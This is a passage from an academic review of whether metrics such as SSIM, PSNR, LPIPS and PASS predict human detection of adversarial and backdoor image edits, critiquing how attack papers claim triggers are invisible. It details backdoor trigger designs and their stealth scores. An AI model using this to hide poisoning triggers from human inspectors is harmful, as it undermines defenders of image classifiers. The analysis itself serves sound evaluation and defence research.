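SSIM did worse than PSNR in both experiments. Fezza and colleagues concluded that pixel norms are unsuitable and that full-reference metrics are a solid alternative. Their figures support this for the $L_\infty$ norm, which attack papers often use as a budget, but they don't support replacing the $L_2$ norm with SSIM. The $L_2$ norm ordered the images better than SSIM did. Its linear correlation was lower (0.914 against 0.936), but PSNR, which carries the same information as the $L_2$ norm, reached 0.962. UQI had the lowest rank correlation of the 15 full-reference metrics in the study.

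SSIM's 0.939 may partly reflect the wide range of edits, which went from invisible to severe. For FGSM, the strongest setting was 200 times the weakest. By the range formula from the section on ordinary distortions, SSIM's linear correlation would fall from 0.936 to about 0.47, and PSNR's from 0.962 to about 0.58, within a group of images that covers a fifth of the full spread of scores.

The size of SSIM's errors also makes it hard to set a cut-off. When Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve from SSIM to the average grade, the root-mean-square error was 0.416 of a grade. If SSIM predicts an average of 4.5 for an edit, and every observer who notices the edit chooses 4 ("perceptible, but not annoying") while the rest choose 5, the prediction implies that half the observers notice it. An error of 0.416 in either direction would change that share to 8% or 92%. SSIM's errors may be smaller for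 faint edits than for the full set, but they would have to be much smaller before a paper could use the prediction to call an edit invisible.

Other researchers have used similar ratings but with less detail about visibility. Mezher, Deng and Karam (2022), in *Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images*, had people rate the visual quality of attacked images compared with the originals, then used the ratings to test popular metrics. They noted no clear consensus on whether metrics developed for compression and transmission suit attacks. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) describes a smaller test of a new attack, in which ten volunteers looked at each pair for two seconds and graded the adversarial image from 1 to 5, where 4 means "good visual quality with slight perceptual distortion". An average near 4 would therefore indicate good quality but also suggest that people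 saw the edit.

### How a finer scale can favour PSNR

Liu and colleagues thought the usual five-grade scale, which they say Mezher and colleagues also used, was too coarse for modern attacks because it puts every imperceptible edit in the same grade. They replaced it with a procedure in two steps. Observers first looked at the pair of images for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they scored the edit below 80 according to how annoying it was.

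If participants saw no difference, they opened a greyscale map of the differences between the two images, amplified 5 times at first and adjustable up to 20 times. An edit that became visible at 5 times scored 80, and one that stayed invisible at 20 times scored 100. Liu and colleagues then divided all scores by 100.

This separates faint edits from one another, but at the top of the scale the observer judges a difference map instead of the edited photograph. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint noise to a picture of fur and a picture of clear sky. The fur may hide the noise better, but the map contains only the noise, so both edits should get about the same score. PSNR also gives them about the same score, while SSIM scores the one in the fur higher. The top of the scale therefore probably favours PSNR over SSIM. A change of hue that doesn't change the grey value wouldn't appear in the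 map at all.

The older scale gives all imperceptible edits the same grade, which is fine for deciding whether an edit is visible. An inspector who can't see either of two edits has no reason to prefer one, even if one is twice as strong. The finer scale is more useful to someone developing an attack who wants a margin of safety.

The new scale can't explain all of SSIM's weaker result, because the standard metrics still did poorly when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only edits that people had seen. A more important reason may be the variety of attacks. All six attacks in the 2019 experiment follow the network's gradient, which usually spreads changes over much of the picture. Liu and colleagues also used attacks that change a few pixels strongly, add square blocks, or generate the edit with a neural network. The $L_0$ norm's correlation fell from 0.915 to 0.182, which shows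 how much the mix of attacks matters. The number of changed pixels indicates damage fairly well if stronger attacks also change more pixels, but very poorly if some attacks make a few pixels glaring.

Viewing distance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. Fezza and colleagues seated people at about seven times the picture's height, and Liu and colleagues at about four times, but Liu and colleagues' pictures had more pixels, so people in both experiments saw about 36 pixels per degree of visual angle.

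There is also some doubt about how well the observers agreed. According to Liu and colleagues' description, they treated a score as an outlier if it fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the average:

$$\bar\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average score for an image, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation among observers and $N$ is 15. The interval extends only about half a standard deviation on each side of the average, because it describes the uncertainty of the average and not the range of normal answers. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would discard about 61% of them. The reported interval widths imply that individual observers typically differed from the average by 8 to 18 points out of 100, while neighbouring grades at the top of the scale are only 5 points apart.

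### Metrics trained on ratings of adversarial images

Liu and colleagues used their ratings to train a metric, A2SM. It compares the features that two neural networks extract from the original and the edited image, and gives more weight to areas where the edit is strong or the picture's content is important. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.978, against 0.827 for SSIM. It also beat six existing learned metrics that they retrained on the same data, the best of which, AHIQ, reached 0.972.

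These correlations are for photographs outside the model's training set. Liu and colleagues assigned 60% of the originals to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, so all edits of a photograph stayed in the same set. However, the test images came from the same 12 attacks and target network as the training images, and the same groups of observers judged them. The result therefore shows that A2SM generalises to new photographs, but not to new attacks.

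AHIQ had a rank correlation of 0.457 with the same ratings when it used its published weights, which its developers had trained on other images. Retraining raised the correlation to 0.972.

Liu and colleagues also trained A2SM on one collection and tested it on another. The table compares these results with those of SSIM, which needs no training. On the adversarial images, the baseline scores are 0.827 for SSIM and 0.885 for PSNR.

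| Other collection | Trained there, tested on adversarial images | Trained on adversarial images, tested there | SSIM tested there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 0.770 | 0.892 | 0.948 |
| CSIQ | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| TID2013 | 0.875 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| PIPAL | 0.767 | 0.531 | 0.340 |

(SSIM's figures for LIVE and TID2013 are about 0.1 higher than the ones given earlier for these collections, probably because of a different version of SSIM.)

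A2SM did best on adversarial images after training on TID2013, but still fell slightly short of PSNR. After training on adversarial images, it was barely better than SSIM on TID2013 and CSIQ, worse on LIVE, and clearly better only on PIPAL. For an attack that resembles the 12 in the collection, A2SM is probably a much better guide than SSIM to how people would score the edit on Liu and colleagues' scale. A researcher would need new ratings to know whether it works for recoloured pictures or new types of trigger.

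A trained metric can also be manipulated, and Liu and colleagues tested this weakness in A2SM themselves. They added a faint pattern, designed to raise A2SM's score, to images that already contained FGSM noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, depending on the strength of the original noise, and by as much as 0.30 for a single image. They therefore recommend using A2SM to evaluate finished images, not to guide an attack while it creates them.

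### Spotting altered faces without the originals

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, used a task closer to real inspection. They attacked face photographs with four methods (NES, Bandits, SimBA and Square) at several strengths, 24 settings in all. Each Mechanical Turk worker first saw an unaltered face and a strongly altered one as examples. The worker then judged ten faces, some altered and some not, as "altered", "not altered" or "can't tell", without seeing the originals.

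Eleven workers judged each face, and Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues took the majority answer. For each setting, they report the percentage of 100 faces that the majority judged correctly. They measured the edits with DSSIM, the distance version of SSIM.

They concluded that DSSIM does not fully capture what people see. In the clearest example, one setting of the Bandits attack and one of the Square attack had the same average DSSIM of 0.033, or an SSIM of about 0.93 by the usual conversion, but people were correct on 54% of the faces with Bandits and 71% with Square. Square changes blocks of pixels, which people may find easier to recognise as artificial than fine noise.

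Each percentage comes from only 100 faces, so chance alone gives it a standard error of about 5 points. The percentages for Square also vary oddly, falling from 71% to 60% at the next strength and then rising to 95%. The 17-point difference is probably real, but one pair of settings is weak evidence of how much the type of attack matters.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues do not report a correlation between DSSIM and accuracy, but one can be calculated from their table of results. Over the 24 settings, the rank correlation with accuracy is 0.76 for DSSIM and 0.77 for the $L_2$ norm, which supports their remark that reporting both measures adds little. Without the five settings with the highest DSSIM, the correlation for DSSIM falls to about 0.59.

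SSIM did better at the top of its range. Eight settings had an average DSSIM of 0.016 or less, which corresponds to an SSIM of about 0.97 or more. In these settings, people who lacked the original were between 42% and 59% accurate, with an average of 52%, which is close to random guessing. This result applies to noise on small pictures of faces and doesn't extend to blocks, because none of the eight settings used Square.

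### Rating how real an image looks

An *unrestricted* attack has no limit on the pixel norm. It may recolour a wall or redraw the background, so long as people still recognise the object and, ideally, find the picture believable. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six such attacks on 346 people. Three change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF), and three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use diffusion models, neural networks that generate images.

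Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images and six attention checks on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The pictures appeared one at a time in random order, so participants never saw an adversarial image beside its original.

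| Attack | Average for real images | Average for edited images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

All six attacks were plainly visible on average. Even for AdvPP, which fooled people best, the gap was more than one point. The study's design probably made the edits easier to spot, because the instructions told people to look for filters, odd colours and unnaturally sharp edges, and half the photographs were modified. The attacks also targeted a network that its developers had hardened against small pixel changes, so they may have needed larger changes to succeed.

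Fazlija and colleagues then calculated how well 15 full-reference metrics predicted the average rating of each edited image. For SemAdv, which shifts hue and saturation, SSIM was the worst of the 15, with a rank correlation of 0.071. The best was TOPIQ, a learned metric, at 0.459. On the other five attacks SSIM was neither best nor worst, so its correlation must lie between the highest and lowest reported for each, which puts it below 0.27 on all five. No metric did well on every attack. TOPIQ's correlation was only 0.267 on DiffAttack and slightly negative on cAdv.

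### Testing for equivalence

Fazlija and colleagues also introduced a better standard of proof for claims that an edit is invisible. Suppose 20 people each see one edited image beside its original and have to pick the edited one, and 13 are correct. This is not significantly better than guessing, so an attack paper might report that people can't see the edit. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of correct answers runs from about 41% to 85%, so the result is also compatible with an edit that most people see. Smaller experiments are less likely to produce a significant difference, even when people can see the edit.

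An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that still counts as negligible, here 0.2 rating points. Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of edited ones. The researcher then tries to reject two hypotheses:

$$H_{1}: \Delta < -0.2 \qquad\qquad H_{2}: \Delta > 0.2$$

The data support equivalence only if they rule out both null hypotheses. A small or careless experiment can't do this, because its uncertainty is too large. Fazlija and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pictures, since each person saw a different random selection of pictures. For all six attacks, they failed to reject $H_2$, with p-values of practically 1. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between networks, also failed the test, with a gap of 1.0.

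Fazlija and colleagues based the limit of 0.2 on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups of participants. For each of the first three attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and compared the groups' average ratings. In the most variable case, the averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.2 on either side of the midpoint.

This limit is sensible for the precision of the experiment, but it doesn't limit how many edits people notice. If an attack lowers the rating of one picture in 20 from +2 to −2 and leaves the other ratings unchanged, the average falls by exactly 0.2. An attacker who poisons thousands of images might be caught because of that one in 20. Papers that test average ratings should therefore also report the share of images that most people recognised as modified.

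The same method would work for SSIM, though none of these experiments used it that way. A researcher could choose a score such as 0.98, collect edits that reach it, and test whether people's detection rate stays within a few points of guessing for each type of edit.

### Why the results for SSIM differ so much

The experiments set people different tasks and used different edits, as the table shows.

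| Experiment | Task | People | Images | Original shown | Result for SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | Raise the edit until it is noticeable | 42 of 68 | 3 photographs, 10 edits each | Yes | Scores differed between just-noticeable edits |
| Fezza and colleagues | Grade the damage | 18 | 360 | Yes | 0.939 |
| Liu and colleagues | Grade the damage, then examine a difference map | 60 | 10,586 | Yes | 0.827 |
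| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Decide whether a face is altered | 110 per setting | 100 per setting | No | 0.76, over the averages of 24 settings |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Rate how real the picture looks | 346 | Successful edits by six attacks | No | 0.071 on SemAdv, below 0.27 on the others |

One objection to the lowest figures is that the raters judged something the metrics don't measure. SSIM measures how much an edited image differs from its original, while the participants in SCOOTER judged whether an image looked real. An edit can be obvious beside the original and still look natural, so even a perfect measure of visible difference might have no correlation with judgments of realness.

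The objection is correct that a low correlation in this experiment doesn't show that SSIM measures difference badly. However, attack papers usually use SSIM to suggest that someone who sees only the edited picture won't be suspicious, and the participants' task tests that. The objection also doesn't explain why TOPIQ did so much better than SSIM on SemAdv, since TOPIQ also uses the original image and was compared with the same ratings.

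SSIM's formula offers a more specific explanation for SemAdv. The attack keeps each pixel's largest colour value and changes the others. When the image is converted to grey, much of this colour change becomes a smooth change in brightness, which barely affects SSIM outside dark areas. But people can easily recognise a purple lizard as unnatural.

Two statistical effects also lowered the correlations for the unrestricted attacks. Fazlija and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single attack at a single setting, and the ratings for cAdv and NCF were nearly all close to −2, which left little variation to predict. Fezza and Liu and their colleagues pooled weak and strong versions of many attacks, so their metrics had a much wider range of distortion to rank.

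The other effect is noise in the ratings. The 61 participants in the NCF experiment gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 edited images, fewer than two per image, and no metric can predict an average of so few ratings very well. SemAdv had almost nine ratings per image and AdvPP about ten, so noise is a much weaker explanation for poor predictions in those experiments.

SCOOTER's low correlations are probably not mainly due to participants judging images without seeing the originals. The workers who judged faces did not see the originals either, yet DSSIM had a correlation of 0.76 with their accuracy. The faces they judged contained added noise, which both lowers SSIM and looks unnatural. The comparison is imperfect because averaging over 100 faces removes the differences between individual pictures that SCOOTER's correlations include. Researchers could test whether seeing the originals matters by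 showing the same recoloured images to two groups, one with the originals and one without.

Across these different tasks, SSIM showed no clear advantage over plain pixel error for adversarial images. PSNR beat it in both experiments where people graded damage, the $L_2$ norm matched it on faces, and the pixel 3-norm came closer to a constant threshold than SSIM did. By contrast, SSIM did better than PSNR in the compression experiment near the threshold of visibility. The difference may be because compression tends to put its errors in texture, which SSIM allows for, while adversarial noise is often fine and evenly spread.

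The experiments conflict on how high an SSIM score must be for an edit to go unnoticed, and here access to the original does matter. Workers who saw only the edited face performed close to chance when the noise had an SSIM of 0.97 or more. Participants who could switch between the original and the edited panda noticed a faint square that would score about 0.997 on a plain background. A cut-off of 0.97 may therefore be adequate for fine noise on faces, but it would be too lenient for that square, at least when viewers have the original.

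## The scores that attack papers report

When a paper on a new attack includes no test with viewers, its claim that people will miss the edit often rests on a table of similarity scores. Researchers differ in the measures they report, the strength of the edits they score, and the values they regard as good.

### PASS, or SSIM after aligning the images

One route by which SSIM entered attack research was the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS). Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, credit it to a 2016 paper on adversarial examples by Rozsa, Rudd and Boult. PASS first aligns the edited image $x'$ with the original $x$, then computes SSIM:

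$$\mathrm{PASS}(x',x) = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\psi(x',x),\,x\big)$$

The alignment $\psi$ is a homography, the transformation that relates two photographs of the same flat surface taken from different angles. It moves the point $(u,v)$ to

$$\left(\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1},\ \ \frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}\right)$$

so eight numbers describe any combination of shift, rotation, change of scale and tilt. The slightly shifted Einstein portraits, which scored about 0.40 on plain SSIM, should score close to 1 on PASS, because the alignment moves them back.

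A homography cannot undo a warp that moves different parts of a picture in different directions, such as the slight warp that the backdoor attack WaNet uses as its trigger. If a 4 by 4 grid of control points defines the warp, it takes 32 numbers to describe, while a homography has only eight. Patches, noise and colour changes leave nothing to align, so PASS is practically the same as SSIM for those edits.

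Li and colleagues used PASS and LPIPS to measure how well they had hidden backdoor triggers. In one attack, they repeated the word "Apple" 100 times and replaced the image's least significant bits with the 4,000 bits of text. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so the text replaces the lowest bit of every value and the second-lowest bit of 928 of them. About 70% of the values can change by at most one level, and the rest by at most three. The table gives the average PASS of this trigger and of two BadNets triggers.

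| Images | BadNets, one pixel | BadNets, four pixels | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.9994 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.9997 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.991 | 0.970 | 0.9997 |

Li and colleagues inferred from these scores that the hidden text would be harder for people to see. They are very probably right, since the text changes the picture so little. But the four-pixel pattern, which they describe as detectable, also scores about 0.97. In the experiment with altered faces, people were close to guessing when the noise had that level of SSIM. PASS ranks the triggers sensibly here, but a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.97 whether a trigger is easy to see.

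### From one score to several

Later papers reported different combinations of measures. *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reported SSIM alone. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reported SSIM and LPIPS for a dataset of adversarial images that tests detectors of AI-generated pictures. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reported the same two measures for backdoor triggers. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

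None of these papers reports UQI, and neither do Li and colleagues or *BackdoorBench*. Fezza and colleagues computed it on adversarial images, but to test metrics rather than to promote an attack. Six papers are too few to show how common UQI is in attack research.

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues used seven measures, including FID and BRISQUE. To compare two collections of images, FID uses a trained network called Inception, which turns each image into a list of features. With $m$ and $S$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the features in each collection, the distance is

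$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID is 0 if the two collections have the same mean and covariance. Because it compares whole collections, a few images with glaring edits among thousands of clean-looking ones may barely change it. Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned images with clean images of the target class. If an attacker relabels dogs and trucks as "plane", those images will differ from real planes even without a trigger, so FID will be well above 0 and will partly measure the false labels.

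BRISQUE, the blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator, scores an image without comparing it to an original. It subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides by the local contrast. In undamaged photographs the resulting values follow a characteristic distribution, and noise or blur changes its shape. A model trained on human quality ratings converts the shape into a score, where lower is better. BRISQUE suits an inspector better than SSIM does, because SSIM needs the original image and an inspector usually doesn't have it. But BRISQUE computes one score for the whole image, so a 3 by 3 patch, which covers under 1% of a 32 by 32 image, may barely change it.

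The other four measures use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. Wu and colleagues found two main exceptions to their conclusion that most attacks are stealthy. The LF attack restricts its trigger to broad, smooth patterns but doesn't limit their strength, which they suggest may explain its large FID. The Input-Aware attack uses a neural network to generate a separate trigger for each image, also without limiting its strength, and the result is often easy to see.

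### The same trigger in different papers

Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers whose final layers are a quantum circuit. They tested on 224-by-224-pixel images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each trigger, they reported the highest SSIM at which the attack still worked.

| Trigger | Edit | Attack success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White patch | 93.9% | 0.999 |
| Blend | Faint second picture laid over the image | 88.4% | 0.916 |
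| WaNet | Slight warp | 94.2% | 0.917 |
| Color | Fixed colour layer laid over the image | 98.6% | 0.928 |
| Qcolor | Red, green and blue each multiplied by a fixed factor | 99.9% | 0.999 |

The white patch scores higher than the warp because it overlaps so few of SSIM's windows. It ties with Qcolor, the attack Guo and colleagues introduced. They too needed evidence beyond SSIM to separate the two triggers, and they use sample pictures to argue that Qcolor looks more natural.

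The comparison also favours Qcolor because a genetic algorithm chose its three colour factors for high SSIM as well as for attack success. For the other triggers, Guo and colleagues used the weakest setting that worked, and the settings they list for Blend are far apart. The Blend attack failed completely when the second picture made up 10% of the mix and succeeded at 15%. For small edits, the loss of SSIM grows roughly with the square of the second picture's share, so the score at 10% would be about 0.96. A version between 10% and 15% may work and still score higher than WaNet and Color, which would change the ranking.

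The score also depends on the model under attack. Against ResNet-18, an ordinary neural network, a 5% blend was enough for a 95% success rate. That blend would have an SSIM of about 0.99 by the same rough calculation. The Blend trigger therefore scores worse in this table partly because the quantum classifier was harder to attack.

Abad and colleagues scored several of the same attacks on CIFAR-10. The table below lists their results and those of Guo and colleagues, along with the visibility label that Wu and colleagues gave each attack.

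| Attack | Label in *BackdoorBench* | SSIM on CIFAR-10 | SSIM on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible | 0.942 | 0.999 |
| Blend | Invisible | 0.495 | 0.916 |
| WaNet | Invisible | 0.943 | 0.917 |
| Input-Aware | Visible | 0.014 | not tested |

In both papers the "visible" BadNets patch scores far higher than the "invisible" Blend trigger, while WaNet matches BadNets in one paper and falls well below it in the other. A reader could not work out the labels from these scores. However, the labels describe types of attack and do not come from viewers, so they may be wrong for an attack at a particular strength. For example, the 20% blend of a Hello Kitty picture that Abad and colleagues used could well be visible.

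Some of Abad and colleagues' scores are also hard to reconcile with standard SSIM. They searched for "alternative triggers", new edits that activate an existing backdoor, and report an average SSIM of 0.252 on CIFAR-10 for edits of at most 8 levels per colour value. An edit this small has a variance of at most 64 in any window. The variance of an edit is also never more than twice the summed variances of the two windows, so the contrast and structure part of SSIM cannot fall below

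$$1 - \frac{64}{32 + 58.52} = 0.293$$

An edit reaches even that minimum only if it turns faint grain into its exact negative. In lightly textured windows, ±8 noise scores about 0.80. The luminance factor could lower the score further in nearly black areas, but it could hardly do so across a whole collection of photographs.

The scores also barely change with the size of the edit. When the limit rises from 8 to 32 levels, the average SSIM for the BadNets model falls only from 0.252 to 0.219, and LPIPS stays at 0.127. In RAID, the same increase lowers SSIM from 0.85 to 0.47. Abad and colleagues may have used unusual settings or compared images that differed by more than the edit, for instance because only one had been rescaled for the network.

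### When PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS disagree

IU is a backdoor attack with a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Lin and colleagues compared it with Univ, an earlier attack of the same type, using a version of Univ that blends its triggers into the picture. IU adds noise instead. A neural network generates the noise, and its training penalises any image whose PSNR falls below a chosen value $p$:

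$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \max\big(0,\; p - \mathrm{PSNR}(x',x)\big)$$

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, $p=26$ | 26.4 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, $p=28$ | 28.7 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, $p=30$ | 30.0 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, $p=32$ | 32.4 dB | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, $p=34$ | 34.1 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 |

Univ has about five times the squared error of the 26 dB version of IU, yet better SSIM and LPIPS scores. One likely reason is that blending can change brightness and contrast smoothly, which lowers SSIM less than fine noise does. For example, if an attacker mixes 20% uniform grey of the same average brightness into a textured picture, the local contrast falls by a fifth but the correlation stays at 1, so SSIM is still about 0.98.

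Lin and colleagues call the Univ trigger "visibly intrusive" and describe the 28 dB version of IU as minimally visible, although that version has worse SSIM and LPIPS scores than Univ. Their judgement agrees with PSNR and may be correct, since PSNR predicted people's ratings of adversarial images better than SSIM did in both experiments that compared the two. But they were judging their own trigger against a rival's. They did print enlarged pictures, because they recognised that a small figure can make a trigger seem invisible.

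PSNR also does not determine SSIM among the five versions of IU. From $p=28$ to $p=30$, the squared error falls by about 26% and the loss of SSIM by 51%. From $p=30$ to $p=34$, the squared error falls by 61% and the loss of SSIM by only 11%. If the noise had kept the same pattern, the two would have fallen by similar proportions. Training with a new limit probably changes where the noise goes as well as how strong it is.

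IU's training controls PSNR directly, which guarantees a high PSNR. SSIM and LPIPS are more informative for IU because its training did not target them.

Li and colleagues found another disagreement for their second type of trigger, a generated pattern whose size they limited with a pixel norm. They considered triggers with a small $L_\infty$ norm, which spread weak changes widely, less visible than triggers with a small $L_0$ norm, which change a few pixels strongly.

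| Trigger | CIFAR-10 PASS | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | GTSRB PASS | GTSRB LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier "Trojan" trigger | 0.961 | 0.041 | 0.892 | 0.032 |
| Limited $L_2$ norm | 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.991 | 0.006 |
| Limited $L_0$ norm | 0.991 | 0.031 | 0.961 | 0.026 |
| Limited $L_\infty$ norm | 0.990 | 0.030 | 0.890 | 0.029 |

On CIFAR-10, the $L_\infty$ trigger is slightly better than the $L_0$ trigger by LPIPS and slightly worse by PASS. On the road signs, it is worse by both measures, which contradicts Li and colleagues' expectation. It also scores slightly lower on PASS than the Trojan trigger on the road signs, although they conclude that their triggers score higher.

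The same rows show that PASS also depends on the pictures. For the $L_\infty$ trigger, it falls from 0.990 on CIFAR-10 to 0.890 on the road signs, while LPIPS hardly changes. Road-sign photographs are often dark or low in contrast, and SSIM exaggerates small changes in dark or low-contrast areas. A paper that tested this trigger only on CIFAR-10 would give a very different impression of it from one that tested it only on road signs.

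In Abad and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs, SSIM and LPIPS rank BadNets and Blend in opposite orders. BadNets has the better SSIM (0.937 against 0.751), but its LPIPS, where lower is better, is about seven times as large (0.107 against 0.015). On CIFAR-10 the two triggers have almost the same LPIPS, 0.018 and 0.019.

Reporting several measures shows when they disagree, but also lets researchers rely on whichever one suits their claim. Abad and colleagues call their alternative triggers "consistently stealthy" because LPIPS stays below 0.29, although SSIM is between 0.16 and 0.27. Researchers could avoid this by stating before the experiment which measure they will use to judge visibility, or by requiring a good score on all of them.

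### No agreed threshold

The papers attach very different descriptions to similar scores:

| Paper | Score | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | SSIM above 0.49 | "High" |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | SSIM of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 | Not called imperceptible |
| Lin and colleagues | SSIM of 0.895 (main setting) | Imperceptible |
| Li and colleagues | PASS from 0.89 to 0.998 | "Extremely close to 1" |

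The scale may explain part of the difference. Unrelated textures have an SSIM of around 0, and a strongly negative score requires light and dark to be swapped. An SSIM of 0.49 is therefore roughly halfway between an unrelated picture and an identical one. Abad and colleagues state that SSIM runs from −1 to 1 and that −1 means completely different images, which would put 0.49 about three quarters of the way up the scale.

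Abad and colleagues cite an LPIPS cut-off of 0.5, above which people are generally supposed to notice a change, but they don't apply it consistently. They describe Input-Aware triggers as perceptible, although these have an LPIPS of only 0.236 on CIFAR-10. That is lower than the 0.28 of the "stealthy" alternative triggers on Tiny ImageNet. The Univ trigger that Lin and colleagues found intrusive is also under the cut-off, at 0.297. RAID's strongest edits, which can change each colour value by up to 32 levels, are under it too, with an average LPIPS of 0.40.

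Lin and colleagues took their range of PSNR limits, 26 to 34 dB, from other papers on invisible backdoors. Reusing published values makes attacks easier to compare, but it doesn't show that people fail to notice edits in that range unless one of the earlier papers tested this.

Eddoubi and colleagues drew the most careful conclusion from their scores. They edited 24,000 pictures, 19,200 of them AI-generated and the rest real, to mislead seven detectors. They used three attack methods and limited the change to any colour value to 8, 16 or 32 levels. Applying each method at each limit produced 216,000 adversarial images.

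| Largest change | Guaranteed PSNR | SSIM, mean and standard deviation | LPIPS, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 30.1 dB | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| 16 levels | 24.0 dB | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.24 ± 0.13 |
| 32 levels | 18.0 dB | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |

(The guaranteed PSNR follows from the largest change.) Eddoubi and colleagues write that such scores can support a claim of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility", so they don't call any of the edits imperceptible, even the weakest. Lin and colleagues do claim imperceptibility for IU's main setting, although its PSNR is no higher than that of Eddoubi and colleagues' weakest edits.

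A threshold can also split images edited by the same attack at the same strength, which RAID's standard deviations show but an average alone would not. The weakest edits have an average SSIM of 0.85, but if their scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the images score above 0.90. A paper that claimed invisibility above 0.90 would have to accept those images and reject the rest.

### Making comparisons fair

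A score table can show which of several edits distorts the same pictures more, according to one measure computed with one program. Even this comparison requires the attacks to be equally effective, because an attacker can raise any trigger's score by weakening the trigger, up to the point where the model no longer learns it.

Li and colleagues showed the trade-off with their hidden text on CIFAR-10. A 200-character text took 300 rounds of training to work, and a 600-character one took only 11, but PASS fell as the text grew. Lin and colleagues likewise found that IU succeeded less often as its PSNR limit rose. Curves like these are more informative than a single table row because a reader can compare two attacks at the same success rate or the same score.

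Curves would also answer the main objection to Guo and colleagues' table, which is that its success rates range from 88% to almost 100%. Their rule of using the weakest version that works is reasonable, but it needs finer steps and a fixed success rate. The ranking would still apply only to the chosen measure. Even a perfectly matched experiment could give a white patch 0.999 and a warp 0.917 without showing which one people notice, and that would have to be tested by asking them.

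### Visual similarity and detection inside the model

Defenders can also look for a backdoor by examining the trained model. How visible a trigger is to people may not predict how clear its traces are in the model.

Li and colleagues tested their triggers against Neural Cleanse, a defence that calculates, for each class, the smallest change that would make the model assign images of all other classes to that class. If this change is unusually small for one class, the defence flags that class as the attacker's target. In a road-sign model whose target was class 28, the defence flagged class 28 and two classes that were not targets when the trigger was a visible 4 by 4 square. It identified the target more precisely when the trigger was fainter, with a very small $L_2$ norm, flagging only class 28. Triggers of this fainter type had the best PASS and LPIPS scores among the generated triggers.

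Li and colleagues then used triggers with the same norm limits but poisoned images from only one class. Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong classes and missed the true target. When they gave each of the 43 classes its own trigger, it flagged nothing, because no class stood out from the rest. Whether the defence worked depended much more on how many classes the attacker poisoned than on the limit on the trigger's norm.

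Wu and colleagues measured how well defences remove a backdoor with the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two points scores 0.94. Most defences scored high against BadNets, but scores against Blend were low on all four image collections. BadNets has the higher SSIM of the two, so a high SSIM does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive a defence.

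A backdoor may also respond to more than one trigger, each with its own similarity score. Abad and colleagues applied BAN, a defence that retrains a model to suppress its backdoor, to four CIFAR-10 models. The original triggers then succeeded 9% to 21% of the time, but newly computed triggers succeeded 74% to 87%. Some of that success may be unrelated to the backdoor, since attackers can also compute targeted edits for models without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tried to rule this out by steering the new triggers towards the internal features that the original trigger activates.

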